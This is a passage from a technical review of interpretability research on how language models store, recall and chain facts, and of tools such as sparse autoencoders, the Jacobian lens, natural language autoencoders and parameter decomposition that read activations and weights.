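The two figures differ mainly because Morris and colleagues count everything the model memorizes about every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and details. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn to read and write the surrounding sentences, which this count leaves out. Capacity was slightly lower when each person had only one fixed biography, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the model memorizing sentence structure. The amount of training also differed. Morris's group trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so their models went through most datasets far more than 1,000 times.

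*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes 3.6 bits per weight as a refinement of the 2-bit estimate and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4. Treating them as measurements of different quantities is safer. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris's method to models that had to memorize random labels and found only 0.78 bits per weight.

The choice greatly affects estimates of how large a model must be. From their figure of 2 bits per weight, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data. In real training data, many facts also appear only rarely and are mixed with text of little value. In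 one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where each useful fact appeared 100 times, mixing seven parts of such text with one part of useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20.

### One fact in several question formats

A database can use a single entry for the capital of France to answer an open question, fill in a blank or check a statement. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva tested whether language models work this way.

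The researchers first followed 230 facts through 105 published intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The facts covered capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, and they tested each one in six formats. They counted a fact as present in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6, and the model as competent in that format once at least 25% of the facts were present.

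If all formats draw on one store, a fact should appear in a new format by a predictable time:

expected step = the later of (fact first present in any other format) and (model first competent in this format)

If the model can answer "What is the capital city of France?" after 90,000 training steps and becomes competent at multiple choice after 99,000, it should be able to choose Paris from a list by then.

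| Format | Example | Model competent from | Facts tested | Present by the expected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | 70,000 steps | 135 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 70,000 steps | 175 | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 85,000 steps | 163 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 steps | 148 | 72.3% |
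| Negative choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | 868,000 steps | 191 | 41.9% |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | Final stage of pretraining | 219 | 65.3% |

In 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format, the fact had not appeared when it should have if it were held in a single store. The figure for the 32-billion-weight version was 50.3%. A stricter or looser threshold changed the smaller model's result by only a few percentage points, but a stricter one reduced the larger model's to 33.5%.

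Some of these failures have a simpler explanation than separate stores. A weak trace in one shared store could pass the threshold in one format long before another. Picking Paris from four options takes less knowledge than producing it unaided, and Elhelo and colleagues found that facts which had appeared in multiple choice were often missing from formats that required the model to write the answer. "The capital city of France is" can also continue correctly with words like "located", so a model may have stored the fact and still give "Paris" a probability below 0.6.

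The researchers also tested statistically whether formats differ only in difficulty. If they do, one number for each fact and one for each format should predict how well the model does on any combination of the two. In the final model, the combination explained a further 23% of the variation. That rules out a uniform difference in difficulty as the only explanation, but a combination can also be hard for its own reasons, such as which wrong cities are among the options.

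### Separate parts for separate formats

The second half of the study looked inside OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Elhelo and colleagues adapted Bayazit's method to select attention heads and MLP neurons, and trained a separate mask for each fact in each format. Their training objective covered all three tests:

- **Necessity.** Switching off the selected parts should reduce the model to guessing on that fact in that format.
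- **Sufficiency.** The researchers replaced "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, then restored only the selected parts' activations from the original prompt. The model should recover the answer.
- **Specificity.** Neither change should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

They also rewarded small selections and checked the results on wordings not used to train the masks. They present OLMo-2-7B answering questions about official languages as a representative case. Switching off the selected parts there cut accuracy on the target by between 29% and 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy on everything else by at most 8%. Restoring the selected parts' activations recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on the target fell by between 10% and 93%, and accuracy elsewhere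 changed by at most 2%.

The researchers had required the masks for different formats of the same fact to share no parts. When they removed this restriction, the masks still overlapped by only about 5% for neurons and under 1% for heads. The neuron overlap is higher than the roughly 0.4% expected from random selections in the same layers, so there may be a small shared core.

Elhelo and colleagues address the possibility that the masks found routes from a single store to each kind of answer. They argue that damaging a route for multiple choice should affect every fact in that format, while damaging the store should affect the fact in every format. They found neither effect. A route could still be specific to both the fact and the format, but they argue that such a route would itself encode which fact it serves, so their conclusion would still hold.

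Whether different formats share a store for a fact matters to someone who wants to remove it. The training objective penalized any selection that affected other formats, so the search would avoid a shared store if there was one. The masks show that the model has parts specific to a fact and a format, but they don't rule out a shared store. Elhelo and colleagues caution that a selected subset of weights may not fully encode the fact, since other weights may contribute in ways the masks don't capture. They also didn't count how many different subsets could support the same answer.

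Their last experiment suggests that the parts for one format remain available to others, and that reasoning in writing lets the model reach a fact in more than one way. When Gemma 2 9B answered questions about landmarks directly, switching off the parts for the format in use cut accuracy by 20% to 72%. When it reasoned in writing first, accuracy fell by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the most important parts for a different format reduced accuracy by at most 8% with direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning.

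This undermines a central feature of the knowledge-base view. Success in one format, such as Petroni's fill-in-the-blank test, is poor evidence about the others. Trying to delete a fact using only open questions may leave it intact in multiple choice. The study covers well-known facts that each model could answer in every format, so rarer knowledge may behave differently. Checking more facts this way takes a lot of compute, as the masks for a single fact took about five GPU-hours.

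### Local or distributed

The case for local storage has become stronger in one respect. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or place. The name follows the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded across different prompts:

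score = (average activation)² / standard deviation

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama was in one of the earliest layers. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

The researchers also tested whether activating an entity's cells was enough for the model to recall facts about it. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average hidden state of many entities, and activated the cells for one of them. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong entity's cell. Activating a single neuron was usually enough. The top-ranked neuron for Obama was also ranked at the top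 for most misspellings and other versions of his name.

Yona and colleagues do not claim that every entity has such a cell. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested, and they were clearest for famous entities. They describe the cells as access points, a more cautious term than stores. A cell that identifies Obama could let the model retrieve many facts stored in other weights, and suppressing it would make all of those facts hard to retrieve.

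Those who favour a distributed account argue from how densely models store information. Models trained to 2 bits per weight kept their knowledge when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each weight to 8 bits, so they were using a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the knowledge must be stored compactly across all layers. One neuron in BERT-base has 1,536 weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about 64 of the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used. BERT may be far from full, but a model close to capacity does not have room to reserve a neuron for each fact.

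Calling a fact "localized" can mean that a probe can read it from a few neurons, that interfering with a few neurons changes the answer, or that changing a small region of weights is enough to alter the fact. These claims need different evidence. Whether a fact counts as localized also depends on the units used to describe it. A pattern spread over thousands of neurons may be a single direction in the space of hidden states, so it is distributed if the units are neurons but compact if they are directions. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weight matrices into simpler parts, is one attempt to find better units.

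Most of the evidence is consistent with a few neurons controlling access to a fact while the information itself is spread over weights that are also used for other facts. The methods give different depths. Dai's neurons were mostly in BERT's top layers, the strongest effect in Meng's experiments was at layer 15 of 48, and 99% of Yona's cells were in the first six of 28 layers. But Dai and colleagues examined the blank where the answer goes, while the other two groups examined the last token of the subject's name. The three groups may have found different steps in the same process, which begins by identifying the subject and ends by producing the answer.

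## How a stored fact is recalled into the hidden states

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to get "Apple" from its weights into the hidden state at "by", which determines the next word. But "Beats Music" comes earlier in the sentence, so recall also involves moving information between tokens.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

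1. At the last token of the subject's name ("Music"), the early MLP layers add many things associated with the subject.
2. Attention brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the hidden state at "Music".

To test the first step, they used the model's final weight matrix to turn the subject's hidden state into a list of its 50 highest-scoring words. They then measured what share of those words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten early MLP layers at the subject's token cut it by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. The words for Iron Man included "Marvel" and "Stark". Those for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia"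 but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the list mixes facts with loose associations.

One experiment tested the order of the steps by stopping the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had its effect in earlier layers, where it lowered that probability by 35% to 45%.

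In 68% of the prompts, what attention added to the last token in at least one layer ranked the final answer above every other word. The same word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting an attribute and not just copying the most prominent one. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some attention head linked the subject directly to the answer, so part of the stored fact may be in the heads. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, found that Qwen models rely more on attention for recall, and GPT-style models more on early MLP layers.

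### The request and the answer at the last token

A hidden state can affect the answer either because it contains the fact or because it determines which fact later layers retrieve. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these roles in the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They asked it questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

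For a pair of countries such as Kenya and China, they subtracted one hidden state from the other. They removed the part of the difference that distinguished continents, along with a part related to choosing between items in a prompt. The remainder gave a direction r of length one, which should represent which country the question is about. If α is how far a hidden state h lies along r from the midpoint of the pair, the two interventions are

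delete the request: new h = h − αr

reverse the request: new h = h − 2αr

The test covered 24 new pairs of countries in two new wordings, 96 questions in all. From the first layer, the direction showed which country the question named, but changing it had a detectable effect on the answer only from layer 28 onwards. The effect peaked at layer 32, where deleting the direction weakened the model's preference for the right continent more than any of eight random changes of the same size. The model still preferred the right continent on all 96 questions. Reversing the direction switched its preference on 15 questions, and replacing the entire hidden state with the other country's switched it on all 96.

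The answer formed gradually. At layer 21, where the request direction began to strengthen, the hidden state was closer to the right continent than to the other country's continent on 70% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 97% at layer 28 and 100% at layer 33. The request therefore grew stronger while the answer was still forming.

Reversing the request at layer 32 also moved the model's later representation towards the wrong continent. Deleting the request had no clear effect on that representation, so the experiment shows that the request direction can steer recall, but not that recall depends on it. In tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, with questions that named two countries, Gemma showed a partly similar pattern, while Llama had no sustained range of layers where changing the request mattered. The experiments made changes only at the last token, so they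 can't show how much of the answer had already formed at the country's name.

### One pair of facts learned in two ways

A model draws different inferences from a fact in its prompt than from the same fact in its weights. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. The table combines its results with those from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) on reversed questions about other invented facts.

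| Question | Both facts in the prompt | Each fact learned from separate training documents |
|---|---|---|
| In which city was Hay born? | Right | Right |
| Who was born in Showing? | Right | No better than chance |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (immediate answer) | Often right | No better than chance |
| The same question, with written reasoning | Right | Usually right |

When the facts are in the prompt, "Hay" and "Showing" both have hidden states that a later token can attend to, so the model can start from either name. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" adjusts the weights to make "Showing" more likely after "Hay", but does not train the model to produce "Hay" after "Showing".

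To answer the question about Russ's spouse, the model has to recall two facts in a row. It has to represent Hay early enough for later layers to look up the birthplace, and in a form those layers can use. If it writes "Hay" first, the name passes through all the layers as a new token, and the model only has to recall one fact at a time.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. When they gave the model a description and asked for the name, it was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first. If they had put the name first, it was right 0% of the time, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Including other facts in both orders during training didn't help. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the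 prompt.

They found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. The training method also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

The gap is much smaller in newer models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. Written reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models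 could recognise answers they had trouble producing.

These results don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web, where the order may differ. Testing whether newer models can do this would require repeating Berglund's experiment with invented facts.

### Chaining two stored facts

Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented trios like Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question, with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn how to chain facts. On the other 243, all four models did well with written reasoning but were at chance when they had to answer immediately.

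The failure doesn't seem to come from the weights holding the two facts in the wrong order. The order would be wrong if, for example, layer 20 supplied Russ's spouse and layer 10 supplied Hay's birthplace, because Hay would be identified only after the layer that supplies the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and the model still failed.

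*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on symbolic facts. When such a model learns a single fact, its lower layers can produce the answer alone, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up a second fact, starting from a hidden state instead of a written name. The model could chain two learned facts if it had already used the second one as the second step of another chain, and otherwise it failed.

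Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers on the missing facts as hidden states, which greatly improved the results. Making the upper and lower halves of the network share weights also worked, because the weights that look up a fact in the lower half can then look it up again in the upper half.

Their explanation may also account for a more positive result from Balesni's group. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts linking people to real things, such as that someone's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it immediately answered about 20% of the questions that required both. Perhaps it had already learned, in ordinary training, to use facts about Scala in texts that only implied the name.

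Models from 2025 and 2026 can chain some real facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

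*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models chain facts given in the prompt and facts recalled from memory, with written reasoning turned off. The questions chained facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The memory test used only chains in which the model could recall each fact when asked about it separately. The prompt test replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-step question correctly from the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. With four steps, they answered at most 12% from memory, while Kimi answered 81% from the prompt.

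Models can still fail to chain facts when the prompt contains them. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (November 2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights and 1,000 billion tokens of training text. On a two-step question about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt, most models scored near the 33% expected from guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50%. Commercial models train on much more text, so the ability to chain facts from the prompt may appear only with enough training.

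### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same training documents either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training), then asked the same test questions.

The model answered reversed questions about Berglund's invented celebrities almost perfectly when the documents were in the prompt, but scored nearly zero after fine-tuning. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose a name that had come after a description in training, and the correct name had never come after one.

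The difference was smaller on other material, such as a collection that described 110 categories of animals and objects using nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals there, perhaps because related facts offered another way to reach the answer. Putting documents in the prompt still worked better for reversals and for combining two statements, but it hardly helped when the documents gave only one fact about a category. For large collections like this one, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, so the comparison was not exactly equal.

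Lampinen and colleagues removed much of the disadvantage by having a model write out reversals and other consequences of the documents, then adding these to the training data. On several tests, this worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt. The weights can therefore support these inferences if the training data states them explicitly.

Learning from the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two as ways to teach models the rules of artificial languages. Fine-tuning did better on new strings that resembled the training examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind.

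### Facts that a model stores but doesn't say

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages, but it could directly recall only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited pages.

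Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. A model that passed each question 92% of the time, independently of the others, would "know" only 0.92⁴, or 72%, of the facts. The difference between rare and common facts is stronger evidence of a recall problem, because the same definitions apply to both.

Researchers can also use probes to look for knowledge that a model doesn't express. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gekhman and others, which found that models can encode a fact internally yet fail to produce it even in a very large number of attempts. A probe that reads the hidden states after a question and a proposed answer can detect such a fact if it scores right answers above wrong ones. But this tests recognition, which is easier than recall because the proposed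 answer can bring related information into the hidden states.

### How written reasoning helps recall

Written reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. All three models found more correct answers with reasoning. In some comparisons, the share of questions that Qwen answered correctly at least once nearly doubled.

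Some of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. Beyond a certain length, more repetition made the results worse, and it never helped as much as real reasoning over many attempts.

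The content of the reasoning also helps. Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, so recalling related facts had made the answer easier to reach.

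Mistakes in the recalled facts make the final answer less likely to be right. On the harder set of questions, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

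Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly with facts already in the weights. Models may not make full use of reasoning by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an explicit instruction to think step by step improved recall in models already trained to reason, and reinforcement learning could teach them to recall more.

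### When a probe finds nothing

A probe on hidden states can detect only information that the current input has brought into them. If a probe finds no trace of Tom Cruise when a model reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the weights may still link the two, and the model may name Pfeiffer when asked for Cruise's mother. The probe may also have missed the link by reading the wrong token or a layer before recall.

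Someone who suspects that a model has stored a fact should therefore vary the input before concluding that it hasn't. They can ask about the fact in both directions, supply the text that probably came before it in training, offer the answer among several alternatives, or let the model reason in writing. If a probe then detects the fact, they should also test the probe on false alternatives, since any name in the prompt can bring up associations. If every attempt fails, the fact is less likely to be in the weights, but another input might still elicit it.

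## Choosing between tools that read activations and tools that read weights

Hidden states show what a model represents on one input, whereas the weights determine what it would do with any input. But the weights are much harder to read, because there are many ways to split a weight matrix into parts.

Take a matrix that copies its input, a pair of numbers, without changing it. It equals both of these sums, where a semicolon separates the rows:

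(1 0; 0 1) = (1 0; 0 0) + (0 0; 0 1)

(1 0; 0 1) = (½ ½; ½ ½) + (½ −½; −½ ½)

In the first sum, one part copies the first number and the other copies the second. In the second sum, one part passes on the average of the two numbers, and the other passes on how far each number is from that average. Both sums equal the matrix exactly. To find out which matches the model's own steps, a researcher has to know which numbers reach the matrix and what later layers do with the result.

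Even with a good list of concepts, reading the weights can be misleading. A model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. These are connections between concepts that are useless or harmful to the model and exist only because the directions overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between concepts went unused over millions of tokens because the concepts they link never appeared together. Someone who read only the weights could mistake such a connection for a mechanism the model uses.

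### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for separating overlapping concepts in hidden states. They describe a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with most of the a's equal to zero

Each direction d is a feature, and a is how strongly it is active. A small network computes the a's from h. Training adjusts this network and the dictionary so that the sum comes close to h while using few features. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. With a good dictionary, the hidden state after the sentence about picking up the key might break down into a lot of "key" and a little "empty".

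Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that this can be difficult and that the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. The features also depend on the dictionary's size. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones.

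A related tool, the transcoder, uses features to predict a layer's output from its input. It therefore describes a step of the computation, but because it is a substitute for the layer, it doesn't show which of the layer's own weights produce that output.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read hidden states as words without training a dictionary. It estimates which words a hidden state would tend to make the model write, now or later in the text.

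For each layer, they compute a matrix J:

J = average of ∂(final vector at token t′) / ∂(hidden state at token t)

Here t′ is the same token as t or a later one, and the average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. The derivative measures how much each number in the final vector would change in response to a small change in each number in the hidden state. If a small increase in one hidden-state number raises a final number by twice that amount in one context and lowers it by that amount in another, the entry of J averaged over these two contexts is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and keeps the general tendency.

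To read a hidden state h, they apply J and then the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

U is the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores, and norm is a standard rescaling. Leaving out J gives an older method, the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used to list the words associated with Iron Man. The logit lens works well in late layers, but it assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same way. The tuned lens instead uses a matrix trained for each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

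In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of "crookedly". In roughly the first third of the model, the lens produced mostly noise.

To test whether these words affect the output, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They then swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the hidden states, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

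A harder test used the model's full representation of each concept, taken from its hidden state when someone asks about it. The researchers split this vector into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the first part put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 5% of the time.

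Some of this difference follows from how the lens is defined, because it picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. Experiments on intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out are better evidence. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model may first have to represent France. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate step changed the final answer more than swapping the answer itself did. This suggests the model used the country to look up the capital.

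The lens misses information that a model uses but isn't poised to output in words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens output. It did appear when they asked what part of speech would come next. The absence of a concept from the lens output is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that information.

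An outside researcher invited by Anthropic to review the work considered the experiments on intermediate steps strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of shared working memory, but regarded the lens as only a rough way to read it. The lens can directly detect only concepts that match a single token, and it is likely to produce some false positives. The reviewer therefore recommended it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The reviewer's team reproduced several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts, but in some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step.

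In a separate test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the word that the model would eventually choose. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also better at predicting words further ahead, a task that should have favoured the Jacobian lens. These models have at most 355 million weights, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on them. The main measure also rewards guessing the next word, whereas the Jacobian lens is most useful for finding words that the model doesn't write. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models, but it does show that the Jacobian lens isn't always an improvement.

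The GPT-2 test also showed that a lens can score well without reading the hidden state. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens now won in seven of the 11 layers, but its top guess was always one of the same nine tokens, such as commas and other filler. Common tokens are often right, so favoring them can improve a ranking score.

Later versions try to reduce the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts hidden states into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, but they call the work preliminary.

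### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't easily express a relation, such as that the key was in the chest and is now with the player. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced a method that describes a hidden state in full sentences. It uses two language models made from copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives a hidden state h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description, z.
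- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that produced h, plus a final linear step.

Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by supervised learning on pairs of descriptions and hidden states. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same hidden state and gets a higher reward for those that give better reconstructions.

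The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's loss to the loss from always guessing the average hidden state. If guessing the average gives a loss of 10 and the reconstruction gives a loss of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so two untrained copies could end up using a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. This alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helped keep the descriptions readable.

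The descriptions can also support causal tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description included "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and cheese instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the hidden state. When they made this change strong enough, the second line ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The hidden state therefore carried some of the plan, although the resulting completions were sometimes odd.

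The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the text never mentions. In one check of the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These error rates are a serious problem for anyone studying a situation model, because the details matter most there. For example, a tool may reliably detect that a story is about boxes but be wrong about which box holds the key.

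Other researchers tested how much the results depend on the summaries used to start training. They trained versions for Qwen2.5-7B and added to every summary a sentence stating that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a constant sentence doesn't help to reconstruct anything. When they instead worked a love of Carthage into every summary, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 200 steps.

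Their last test asked Claude for deliberately false summaries. The table compares the resulting version with one that had normal summaries.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, even though nearly everything the second wrote was false. One explanation is that the descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, and this helps the reconstructor more than the rest of the description does. A version trained only on the summaries' final paragraphs, which describe the end of the text, reached 0.67. False statements may also follow patterns that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

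A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a description is true. The test used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 wrote far more plausible claims. But that version explained only 61% of the variance, so a description's accuracy need not match its reconstruction score in larger models either.

### Splitting weights into parts

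Parameter decomposition tries to explain the weights themselves. In a paper from Goodfire, an interpretability company, published online in May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix W into rank-one parts, the simplest matrices that can do anything:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part measures how much of the direction v is in its input and adds that much of the direction u to its output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate overlapping computations.

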